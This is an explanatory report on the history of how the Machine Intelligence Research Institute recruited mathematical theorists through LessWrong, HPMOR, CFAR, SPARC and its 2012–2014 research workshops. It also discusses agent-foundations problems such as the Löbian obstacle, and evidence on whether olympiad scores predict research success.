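# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruited theorists through rationalist channels

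## What MIRI was and what kind of researcher it wanted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 until it changed strategy in 2024, its main work was mathematical theory. It looked for many of its theorists in the rationalist community, a group of people who study how to reason better, centred on the web forum LessWrong and related blogs, meetups and organisations.

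Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013, but this report uses "MIRI" throughout. The founders said they wanted to create a self-improving AI that would be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for a system with humane values. For the first four years Yudkowsky was its only researcher. In April 2003, almost six years before LessWrong launched, he told a mailing list that the project needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract their attention by writing a book on rationality.

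By 2006 most of MIRI's effort went into outreach, above all the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed MIRI's staff, they listed only four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000, and a visiting fellows programme that cost about $15,000 a month. They also described outreach as groundwork for a future research team. In 2012 MIRI took in $1.63 million and spent $1.31 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Those sums included the Summit and a training programme that MIRI was about to shed, and in 2013 spending fell to $702,000. At the end of that year MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

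MIRI turned to mathematics under Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and stayed until 2015. In December 2012 MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and put most of the proceeds into a fund for researchers. MIRI wrote in its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) that twelve years of "movement-building" had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, and that the next job was to recruit "top-level math talent". The sale also obliged MIRI to change its name, and it chose the new one partly with recruiting in mind. Researchers it consulted had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan, MIRI (2013) reported when it announced the new name.

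In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) gave two main reasons for favouring mathematics over more of the forecasting and strategy research it had also done. Good strategic research was hard to buy, because few people had the knowledge for it and most of the existing analysis had not been written down. Mathematics was also easier to interest academics in, because a mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Muehlhauser supported the second reason with an anecdote. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read it and commented. This was not a collaboration, but it was encouraging for an institute with almost no academic standing.

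In the longer term, MIRI hoped to turn vague questions into exact ones. Its *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* used causation as the model. Philosophers had argued about causation for centuries. Then in the 1990s Judea Pearl and others worked out mathematically when data alone can reveal a cause, and engineers wrote software that used the result. MIRI wanted people who could take questions about AI from philosophy to mathematics.

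### Agent foundations

MIRI's mathematical research became known as agent foundations, after the research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein were MIRI researchers, and Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015. They used chess to explain the need for theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody could complete such a search, but programmers could use his description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description of intelligence in general before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

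One question MIRI's researchers studied was how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. A program that acts only on what it can prove in some formal system might be able to build a cleverer program that works the same way. The original program cannot check each of its successor's future actions beforehand, because if it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It has to approve the successor on the general grounds that the successor does only what it has proved to be safe, and that whatever the system proves is true.

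The second half of that argument fails. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The first program can therefore approve an action of its successor only if its own system can already prove that particular action safe, so it must still check each action individually. It could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system, whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

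MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. The strongest repairs lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can produce an agent that puts a task off for ever because it always trusts its successor to do it, as *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains. Progress was slow. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, says that the results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold.

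Soares and Fallenstein accepted the objection that no practical AI would decide everything by formal proof. They answered that a system might still require something close to proof before a step as risky as rewriting itself, and that many of the same obstacles had recurred in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

The other question is how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle doubt about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it can't describe someone who knows exactly which machine is in the box but can't say where the ball will come out because working it out would take too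 long.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a purer case, a bet on the 50th digit of pi before anyone has calculated it. The answer follows from the definition of pi, so under the standard rules of probability the right digit must have a probability of one and the other nine zero. A reasoner with limited time has to break those rules, for example by giving each digit a probability of one in ten, which seems sensible. The problem is to say which ways of breaking the rules are reasonable.

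The usual approach in logic spreads probability over complete, consistent theories, each of which labels every sentence true or false without contradiction. A limited reasoner can approximate this by keeping each theory until it finds a contradiction. It also needs starting probabilities, which are hard to choose. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computation could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory replacement and were not sure which properties it should have.

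The two questions draw on mathematical logic (especially the theory of provability), probability, computability, and decision theory, which is the study of what makes a choice rational. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the decision theory problem with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so standard causal reasoning leads to betrayal. Yet the copy is bound to make the same choice, and two programs that cooperate both do better than two that betray. To choose well, the program would have to reason about what would follow if its own code gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is again a question about logical facts it has not worked out.

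This work required people who were comfortable with proofs, willing to move between mathematics, philosophy, computer science and economics, and content to work on problems when it was still unclear how to state them correctly. They did not need experience building AI systems.

Muehlhauser came to think that motivation mattered too. In the spring of 2013 he had presented it as an advantage that mathematicians could help without caring about AI. In his account of that year's research in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he still held that much of the work could be done that way, but added that the people who had contributed most thought about the problems explicitly in terms of Friendly AI, while others could spend all day on related problems that were of no use to MIRI. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on Muehlhauser's impressions. He also defined "Friendly AI research" as roughly what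 Yudkowsky thought it was, which favored people who already shared Yudkowsky's view of the problem. Still, as a guide to hiring, it favored recruiting Yudkowsky's readers.

### LessWrong, the Harry Potter novel and CFAR

Those readers had first gathered at Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there about probability, cognitive bias and the nature of evidence, and in February 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a forum where anyone could publish and argue. The essays, which he finished that April, are known as the Sequences. MIRI regarded the forum as its own website and, in its report on 2009, called it "a key venue" for recruitment; many of that year's visiting fellows had discovered MIRI there. People outside MIRI's staff also did research there. Much of the progress on new decision theories after 2010 came from outsiders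 such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, who worked through the forum and a related mailing list.

Yudkowsky reached a wider public with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan-fiction novel whose hero approaches magic as a scientist would. He published it online in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), the novel "has proven to be a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

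The effect of the writing is clearest in donations. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI, and published the answers in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong and four named HPMOR. Researchers may not have arrived in the same proportions as donors, but the survey does show that the readers who might become colleagues belonged to the same audience as the donors who paid the salaries. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time with the ideas discussed there, and decided to steer new contacts towards those communities before asking them for anything.

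The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the ideas in the Sequences in person. According to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. It developed within MIRI, which included CFAR's expenses and donations in its own accounts during 2012. By 2013 CFAR had separate finances. Some donors who had supported MIRI for its rationality training moved to CFAR, as both organisations had planned.

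MIRI and CFAR kept many ties after they separated. Salamon had been a MIRI research fellow before she became CFAR's executive director. MIRI celebrated the move in its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), and its tax filings list her as a board member from 2015 on. Critch later joined MIRI's research staff. CFAR's *Official Records* list a grant from MIRI for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers. Both organisations worked in Berkeley, where MIRI moved in 2013 to a larger office two and a half blocks from the university campus, with room for visitors and workshops. In later years the two staffs shared a lunch table, though most MIRI employees seldom sat at it.

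### From reader to employee

A stranger could become a MIRI theorist through a series of steps. They first read the Sequences, HPMOR or one of MIRI's papers, then made contact, perhaps at a meetup, in a LessWrong discussion or by filling in a form. MIRI then saw them at work for some days or weeks, at first as visiting fellows and from November 2012 at research workshops. Some then became loosely attached to MIRI as interns or as research associates, who were unpaid collaborators with jobs or degree courses elsewhere. The last step was a paid post, usually as a research fellow.

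MIRI built parts of its recruitment process deliberately. The website it launched in February 2013 had separate application pages for volunteers, interns, visiting fellows and research fellows, and its review of 2014 described a "funnel" from prospecting to hiring. For a small employer, the most important stage was trying researchers out before hiring them. In April 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI might or might not hire mathematicians that year, because a workshop cost only about $5,000 and was a cheaper way to find out who was productive than paying a salary.

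Many hires skipped steps. MIRI took on two researchers, Kaj Sotala and Alex Altair, in 2012, when the research workshops had barely begun. Soares taught himself mathematics from textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses while working at Google. He attended his first workshop in December 2013 and had a job offer soon afterwards, without first being an intern or associate. MIRI invited Jessica Taylor, then at Stanford, to its April 2013 workshop, but she did not start full-time until August 2015. Critch, a founder of CFAR, was at the same workshop, but the invitation was hardly his "first contact" with MIRI because he already knew the organisation from the inside.

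## Readers, volunteers and the 2012 plan to find young mathematicians

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users moved into a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly final disaster. That December, Anna Salamon, then on the staff of MIRI (known as SIAI under its old name), described the stay and invited more people to come in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). Visiting fellows could now arrive at any time of year, and by 2010 MIRI was offering stays of a week to three months. It covered room, board and flights, at about $1,000 a month for each fellow, but paid no stipend.

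Applicants sent a short email explaining why they were interested and what skills they had, with some evidence. They could add a CV or ideas for projects. Salamon worried more about good people not applying than about bad applications. She said more than one capable person had held back because they doubted they were good enough, and she told readers, "Let us be the one to say 'no'."

She wanted people who could get things done, took rationality seriously and cared strongly about existential risk. She counted "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" as a bonus, along with extraversion, web design, a legal background and being usefully different from the typical LessWrong user. Fellows could do research on decision theory, edit a forecasting website, improve the LessWrong wiki, make popular videos or draft academic papers about AI risk.

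A Swedish programmer who came for five weeks in 2009 helped with the Singularity Summit website, worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, and read a lot. The programmer came back that autumn and found a software job nearby, partly to donate some of the salary.

At least two people from the house, Shulman and Kaj Sotala, later did research for MIRI. By 2013, much of MIRI's strategic analysis was still only in Shulman's and Yudkowsky's heads, which annoyed readers who wanted it in writing. Sotala was at the house in the spring of 2010, when Yudkowsky was stuck on a book about rationality and had found that he wrote more in company. With Sotala sitting beside him, Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day. MIRI hired Sotala in 2012, and he later wrote a survey of proposals for dealing with AI risk with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Shulman and Sotala both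 worked mainly on strategy and exposition. They fit Salamon's request for able generalists, though two cases are not many.

Around 2002, Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard in a page for people who wanted to program a self-improving AI. Several readers of Salamon's call said the page had put them off MIRI altogether. One remembered reading that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Yudkowsky replied that the page applied only to the final programming team, not to other work for MIRI. He added that people who wrote to him instead of Salamon would get his attention by mentioning something like the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. He also said that Salamon could work with a much wider range of people than he could. By the following May, MIRI had included "a tendency to win math competitions" among the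 traits it wanted in its call for summer fellows.

For a while, though, the programme moved towards self-improvement. *Call for Volunteers* sought people to teach the fellows practical and social skills outside the usual LessWrong range. *Rationality Boot Camp* announced that ten weeks of training would replace the usual visits in the summer of 2011. Participants would practise betting at the right odds, mindfulness meditation and "Rejection Therapy", which means making requests they know will be refused. CFAR took over this kind of teaching in 2012, and MIRI went looking for mathematicians.

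### "Superhero mathematicians"

In June 2012 Muehlhauser published a series of LessWrong posts about what donations to MIRI could buy. One of them, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, was about the people who might one day build a Friendly AI. He was not sure that MIRI should host such a team, but he thought preparing for one was worthwhile because it would make MIRI a better organisation and bring in people who would be useful whatever it decided.

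The members would need to be very good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would have to invent a lot of it. They would need to be trustworthy, since some of the work could be dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. They would also need to be deeply committed to reducing AI risk, because otherwise a hedge fund or Google might hire them away, along with everything they knew. Muehlhauser also asked for altruism, determination and unusual rationality. He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and conceded that the number of them on Earth "may be very close to 0".

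Few people meet even the mathematical condition. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule counted 2,272 medallists among IMO competitors between 1981 and 2000, a little over a hundred a year. If one in fifty of them also met Muehlhauser's other five conditions, there would be about two possible recruits a year worldwide.

He proposed that MIRI make its own recruits, starting with mathematical ability because it seemed harder to change than the other qualities. MIRI would find people with enough ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. From those it would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working, try them out for three months and keep the best. The visiting fellows programme had worked in the opposite order, taking in people who already cared about the cause and then finding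 out what they could do.

Wei Dai, who had contributed to decision theory through LessWrong, doubted that the qualities on the list went together. He argued that a very rational person would be uncertain about morality and might not look especially altruistic. Such a person would probably consider AI risk the best thing to work on but be ready to change their mind, and so would fall short of being deeply committed. Dai also thought the plan implied a team of one philosopher, Yudkowsky, and a group of mathematicians, and he asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. He would have looked for people who strongly suspect that every idea has a flaw. Muehlhauser thanked him and said he was writing a follow-up.

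Another reader joked that MIRI would have to tell a donor that it was training high-school students because it couldn't find researchers it trusted, that the project leader had written some excellent Harry Potter fan fiction, and that all the results were secret. The concern behind the joke was reasonable, because an outsider can judge a mathematician by published work, and a team of unknown young people working in secret would have had none to show.

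### SPARC and the books

In another post from the same series, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser explained how MIRI would find these people. He wanted to look among the young because he thought they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, not yet entrenched in careers and competition for status, and better at inventing new mathematics, because of "cognitive decline with age". He called HPMOR one of MIRI's best tools for reaching them and wrote that a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments had read it.

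One project already under way was SPARC, a summer camp on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, which Muehlhauser expected to cost roughly $30,000. The first camp ran from 6 to 13 August 2012 and was free to the students. It had no classes on existential risk, but Muehlhauser expected it to draw talented people towards what he called "efficient altruism", an early name for the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. The organisers filled the places for top talent by posting written invitations to students they particularly wanted.

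SPARC relied heavily on contest results to choose its students, according to Paul Christiano, a MIRI research associate who had won a silver medal at the IMO. Christiano thought the contests were useful early signs of general intelligence. SPARC's instructors were also already known and respected in the community around the contests.

A reader asked why MIRI needed its own camp when Ross and PROMYS, two established American summer programmes, had very good teachers, long experience and much more money. The reader suggested that MIRI could let them teach the mathematics, then approach the students when they were older. Muehlhauser answered that those programmes did not teach what SPARC taught, "and they don't put these young students into contact with us". Another reader compared the dates of seven leading summer programmes and found that SPARC overlapped with the end of three.

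SPARC was a slow way to hire researchers because its students were still at school. It cost about as much as six of the research workshops MIRI ran the following year. When a reader of the team post pointed out that such recruits would need five to ten more years of study before they could do even basic research, the reply was that MIRI could use the time to interest them in rationality and existential risk. A seventeen-year-old at the first SPARC would normally have finished a doctorate in about 2022, two years before MIRI gave up mathematical theory as its main work.

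MIRI also hoped to reach students through books. It planned to print the first few chapters of HPMOR cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading mathematics and computer science departments, and to send *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press, to lists of bright students. One reader thought that unsolicited books would look like spam and make MIRI seem like a group of cranks. Another replied that a book from a vanity press would give that impression, but one from Oxford would look legitimate.

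With more money, Muehlhauser wanted to sponsor the International Mathematical Olympiad and a high-school programming contest, and to send people to both. He also wanted a network of mathematically able people to talk to promising students, so that any who became interested had a "next person" to speak to. He hoped to publish a list of open problems in Friendly AI that would attract even people who did not think AI risk was important.

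### Did the novel bring in researchers?

In 2013 Muehlhauser made a stronger claim for HPMOR, writing that it had become the most common answer when he asked "newly useful people", such as donors and workshop attendees, how they had found MIRI. He was responding to a complaint that Yudkowsky should be writing up his ideas on strategy, and the remark helped explain why a summer spent on more chapters might be a better use of Yudkowsky's time. Muehlhauser gave no numbers and did not separate donors from researchers.

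In his survey of large donors, by contrast, far more named Yudkowsky's blog posts than the novel. Both accounts can be right, because someone giving thousands of dollars in 2013 may well have been reading Yudkowsky since before the novel began, while "newly useful" people were by definition recent arrivals.

Figures from 2012 suggest that many LessWrong users had not come to the site through the Sequences. Of nearly 1,200 who answered questions about their reading, about a quarter had read nearly all of these essays, but 99 had not known they existed. The organiser told those 99 that the author had also written HPMOR, evidently expecting them to know the novel. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's impression, but few of those people could have been potential researchers.

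Individual accounts differ. In the discussion under *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum* (2025), one IMO medallist said that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of why they went into AI safety. Another saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were a very useful audience.

They were arguing about a project that had already tried Muehlhauser's idea on a far larger scale. Mikhail Samin, who wrote the post, had raised money from the public to print HPMOR in Russian. The print run was about 21,000 copies, each in three hardcover volumes. Most of the 15,000 copies his team had distributed by January 2025 went to people who paid for them, and another 2,126 went to libraries. From December 2022 the team also sent the novel to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for it, often with books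 on AI or existential risk. About 1,500 current and former students received a copy, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Delivery cost around $5 a copy.

Samin believed that almost everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR, but he presented this as anecdotal. His team had done very little to find out whether the gifts had the same effect. It had contact details for all 1,500 students, and by January 2025 it had sent them one email, which told those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple became fellows. Samin said he had no time to do more and asked for a Russian speaker to go through the list of medallists and offer to call the promising ones.

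The team published some results in May 2026 in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of those who rated the novel gave it ten out of ten. But all the olympiad winners had requested the book and some had already read it, so high marks were to be expected, and enjoying a novel doesn't mean a reader will change career. The team still had 5,500 copies, was spending its own money and was still asking for ideas about what to do with its readers, because it lacked the "next person" of Muehlhauser's 2012 plan.

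The people behind a separate project, who had thought about this problem, received a $28,000 grant in 2019 to give HPMOR to olympiad contestants. The grantmaker preferred mathematics contests to others partly because students who liked the book could go on to SPARC or to ESPR, a similar camp in Europe. The pandemic kept the 2020 contestants at home. Samin, who had nothing to do with the grant, thought the recipients should have returned most of the money.

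### What olympiad scores predict

One reader of the team post asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" Some suspected that MIRI had taken the idea from Christiano, but someone on MIRI's side admitted in a reply that "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul".

A study by Agarwal and Gaule now provides good evidence on part of the question. They searched databases of mathematics doctorates and publications for all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. IMO contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, and this group averaged 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. The economists then estimated how later achievements rose with the score, comparing people from the same country and allowing for the year they competed.

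| Outcome | Average for all contestants | Change with each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 7% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Mathematical publications | 3.3 | 2.6% |
| Citations of those publications | 35 | 4.3% |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | 0.12 percentage points |
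| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points |

A contestant who scored one standard deviation higher was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, a large difference when the average is 22%. Points on the two hardest problems seem to have mattered somewhat more than points on the other four.

In their online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule tested whether a medal itself helps a career, whatever the winner's ability. They compared contestants who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a better one, with those who had just missed it, and found no clear difference in doctorates or publications. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the view that the score reflects something the student already had, which could be talent or practice. The economists did not try to separate the two.

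Their most striking finding was that, among people with doctorates in mathematics, gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading departments. This rests on very few people, since fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. The prize is also only open to mathematicians up to the age of 40, which favours those who start early, as contest winners do.

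Agarwal, Gaule and Yuyan Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, avoided the age limit by using 126 scientific prizes. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists won at least one of these prizes between 2010 and 2023, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the university with the highest rate. So if Muehlhauser had to choose among seventeen-year-olds, he picked a very good indicator.

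He had also written as though a team member would need to be at that level, but the evidence for this is weaker. IMO contestants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. Some of the other winners were too old to have competed, because the United States joined the contest only in 1974 and China in 1985. Even so, a recruiter who looked only at IMO contestants would have missed most of the best mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule also deny that doing well at the IMO is necessary for success in research. Christiano had made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that most people at "IMO medal-winning level" had no medal and that some medallists were not at that level. He described himself as a very marginal medallist.

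The contests also draw few women, who have made up less than a tenth of IMO contestants. LessWrong had much the same imbalance. In a 2011 survey of its users, 92 of the 1,090 respondents said they were women. Looking for contest winners would therefore do little to correct the bias of recruiting through the forum.

Many medallists leave mathematics. When Agarwal and Gaule searched for medallists online, they found 24% working in university mathematics, 12% elsewhere in universities and 18% in industry. Evan Chen (2016) wrote in *Against the Research vs. Olympiads Mantra* that until about 2010, former students of the American training camp for the IMO saw research as the virtuous path and a job in software or finance as a kind of defection. Chen, an olympiad coach, was tired of hearing that olympiads are not research, because in his experience people said it only to belittle medallists.

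MIRI's readers had a more practical reason. Several of them argued that contest winners have years of training in solving problems designed to be solvable, and that a good researcher needs a different skill. A reader who taught high-school mathematics had noticed that students who were good at contests and little else often avoided any problem they were not confident of solving. Another thought MIRI would do better with more ordinary mathematicians who met its other conditions. This reader said a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many more who can understand those ideas and work out the details.

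Agarwal and Gaule found that high IMO scores do predict success in ordinary mathematical research, though they give similar reasons why they might not have. Contestants know that every problem has a solution and must find it within hours, alone and without books, whereas research can take years and includes deciding what to ask. Much of MIRI's work consisted of turning vague questions about reasoning into exact ones, which is very unlike solving a contest problem, and nobody has measured whether IMO scores predict success at it.

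When someone at MIRI asked for a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than contests and early test scores, a reader replied, "Past achievement in original math research, of course." The objection was that young people seldom have any. People who sat on graduate admissions committees had told one commenter that most research by high-school students and undergraduates was bad. When it was good, it was hard to know how much the student had done, because a supervisor might have chosen the problem and planned each step, whereas contests set everyone the same problems.

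This is a fair defence of using contests to choose teenagers, but it does not explain why MIRI should have chosen teenagers when it could, as another reader suggested, "simply court proven mathematical researchers". A recruiter can judge anyone with a doctorate by reading their papers, and neither of the economists' studies compares olympiad scores with published work as a predictor of a researcher's future work. The case for ignoring older mathematicians therefore had to rest on Muehlhauser's beliefs about age.

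### Does mathematical ability fade with age?

In the spring of 2009, when MIRI first looked for summer interns on LessWrong, it said that it mostly wanted older people with real achievements, though it would give special consideration to young people who showed promise. Three years later Muehlhauser favored young people instead, without citing any research for this view.

One reader asked whether MIRI would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was then 60. Muehlhauser said that it obviously would not, and that aiming at young people did not mean excluding everyone else. The reader also thought MIRI should be ready for a more realistic candidate, a successful mathematician of 40 who might decide to spend the rest of their career on something that would help humanity. Yudkowsky was already 32 at the time.

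Another reader posted a summary of a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton. According to the summary, mathematicians are most productive in their late twenties or early thirties, and their output later falls to less than a quarter of its peak. The average quality of each contribution does not change with age, however, and exceptional researchers remain unusually productive for their age throughout their lives. The same reader then recalled once citing other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Someone suggested that the findings differed because the 1988 review relied heavily on research from the 1960s or earlier.

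Taken at face value, Simonton's findings only partly support Muehlhauser's case for recruiting young mathematicians. They suggest that a mathematician of 50 will write fewer papers than one of 30, but that each paper is as likely to be good. Output might also fall for reasons other than lost ability, such as teaching and administration, and a research institute could relieve people of those duties. Most of the older mathematicians MIRI might have approached had also already shown that they could do research, while its young recruits had not.

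Muehlhauser's other two reasons, about who would join, are more convincing. A student with no career has less to lose by joining an obscure institute than a tenured professor does, and may be more willing to listen to an unusual argument about AI. He gave no evidence for either claim, but MIRI had almost no academic standing in 2012 and little to offer an established mathematician.

MIRI did not have much to offer contest winners either. In the post *Mathematicians and mathletes*, Muehlhauser invited people with top contest results or successful academic careers to contact him, and asked them what MIRI would need to recruit young contest winners. The two most common answers were earlier technical results and "one or two cool people already on the team". Most did not care about peer review, but wanted to see that the problems were solvable and that MIRI could solve some of them. Muehlhauser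 was cautious about these answers because people are often wrong about their own motives, and said that he was collecting other kinds of evidence.

MIRI was weak on both counts. A critic of the team post complained that none of MIRI's core staff had any interesting achievements in mathematics or had even studied it in depth. Christiano had a medal and was already working on MIRI's problems, but he was an unpaid associate.

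## The research workshops, 2012 to 2014

The contest winners Muehlhauser consulted had wanted evidence that MIRI could solve some of its own problems. MIRI got its first such result in November 2012, when it brought four people together for a week as an experiment. Yudkowsky was the only staff member. Paul Christiano came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász came from Google. At least two of the guests already knew the problems. Christiano was a MIRI research associate, and Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky several times, most recently in the summer of 2009, when they worked on the Löbian obstacle, among other subjects.

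The four met from 11 to 18 November, according to MIRI. Christiano brought an idea, and the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that seemed to work, as Yudkowsky recalled in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

The idea concerned truth. In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that a language expressive enough for ordinary mathematics cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". Christiano proposed that a formal system might describe its own probabilities instead. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ. The group showed that P can obey a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

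if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In words, whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Yudkowsky tested this on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gave it 20%, it would be certain that the probability was below 30%, and so certain that the sentence was true, which contradicts the 20%. If it gave 50%, it would be certain that the sentence was false, which is also a contradiction. That leaves only 30%, where the system is certain that the probability lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.01% but uncertain which side of 30% it falls on, so no contradiction follows.

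MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky listed the result's limits. The proof used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but gave no way to compute them, and nobody had yet shown that they would help a program trust its successor.

LessWrong readers checked the draft. One pointed out that the main theorem was trivially true as printed. The authors had left a prime mark out of the statement, but their proof established the stronger claim they had intended. Another reader admitted that they had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically notable. That October, Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic seminar, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* has the video.

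### How the workshops ran

MIRI decided to hold more workshops to find people to hire, introduce its problems to other researchers, and make progress on those problems. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from that October, presents workshops as MIRI's main tactic, with as much of the community-building as possible left to CFAR.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* and its announcement of the April 2013 meeting list participants, which makes it possible to trace who later joined the staff. Thirty-five people took part in the first seven workshops, including Yudkowsky, who attended them all.

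| Workshop | People | Attending for the first time | Newcomers MIRI later hired | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Probability and self-reference |
| April 2013 | 12 | 8 | 4 | Many problems at once |
| July 2013 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Löbian obstacle, unproved statements |
| September 2013 | 11 | 8 | 0 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 | 11 | 6 | 0 | Löbian obstacle, unproved statements |
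| December 2013 | 13 | 6 | 1 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |
| May 2014 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Decision theory, trust in successors |

All but one of the workshops took place in Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November 2013 workshop at Oxford. The April workshop lasted three weeks, though only five people stayed throughout, and MIRI used it to find out which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to help. The others lasted about a week and had narrower subjects.

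Until June 2013 MIRI chose whom to invite to its workshops. It then put an application form on its website, and by the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications. It had judged 60 of the applicants promising and had 47 still to consider, and 23 of the applicants had attended a workshop. About half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. The number of first-time attendees between July and December was also 23, which suggests that MIRI asked even the guests it had sought out to fill in the form. When MIRI announced the December workshop, it encouraged people with a strong mathematics background to apply even if they couldn't come that week, because it told applicants about future workshops long before it announced them publicly.

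Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. Seven people attended only the first day of a workshop, among them the mathematician Nik Weaver. He had written a paper in response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on the Löbian obstacle, and in December he gave a tutorial on it, as MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) records. Participants spent the rest of the week on research. In September, for instance, they brainstormed exact problem statements in decision theory and made up new puzzles to test their theories on. When MIRI asked first-time attendees how happy they were to have come, their median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

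Some of the results were negative. The July group studied reasoners that learn mathematics from examples, as a scientist learns from experiments. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, can be checked one number at a time. A reasoner could grow more confident in such a claim as it checked more cases, and approach certainty if the claim was true. The twin prime conjecture, that there is always a further pair of primes two apart, is more complicated because no finite search can refute it. The July participants proved that a reasoner built to become certain of every true claim of the Goldbach type can end up giving some true claims of the twin-prime type a probability of zero.

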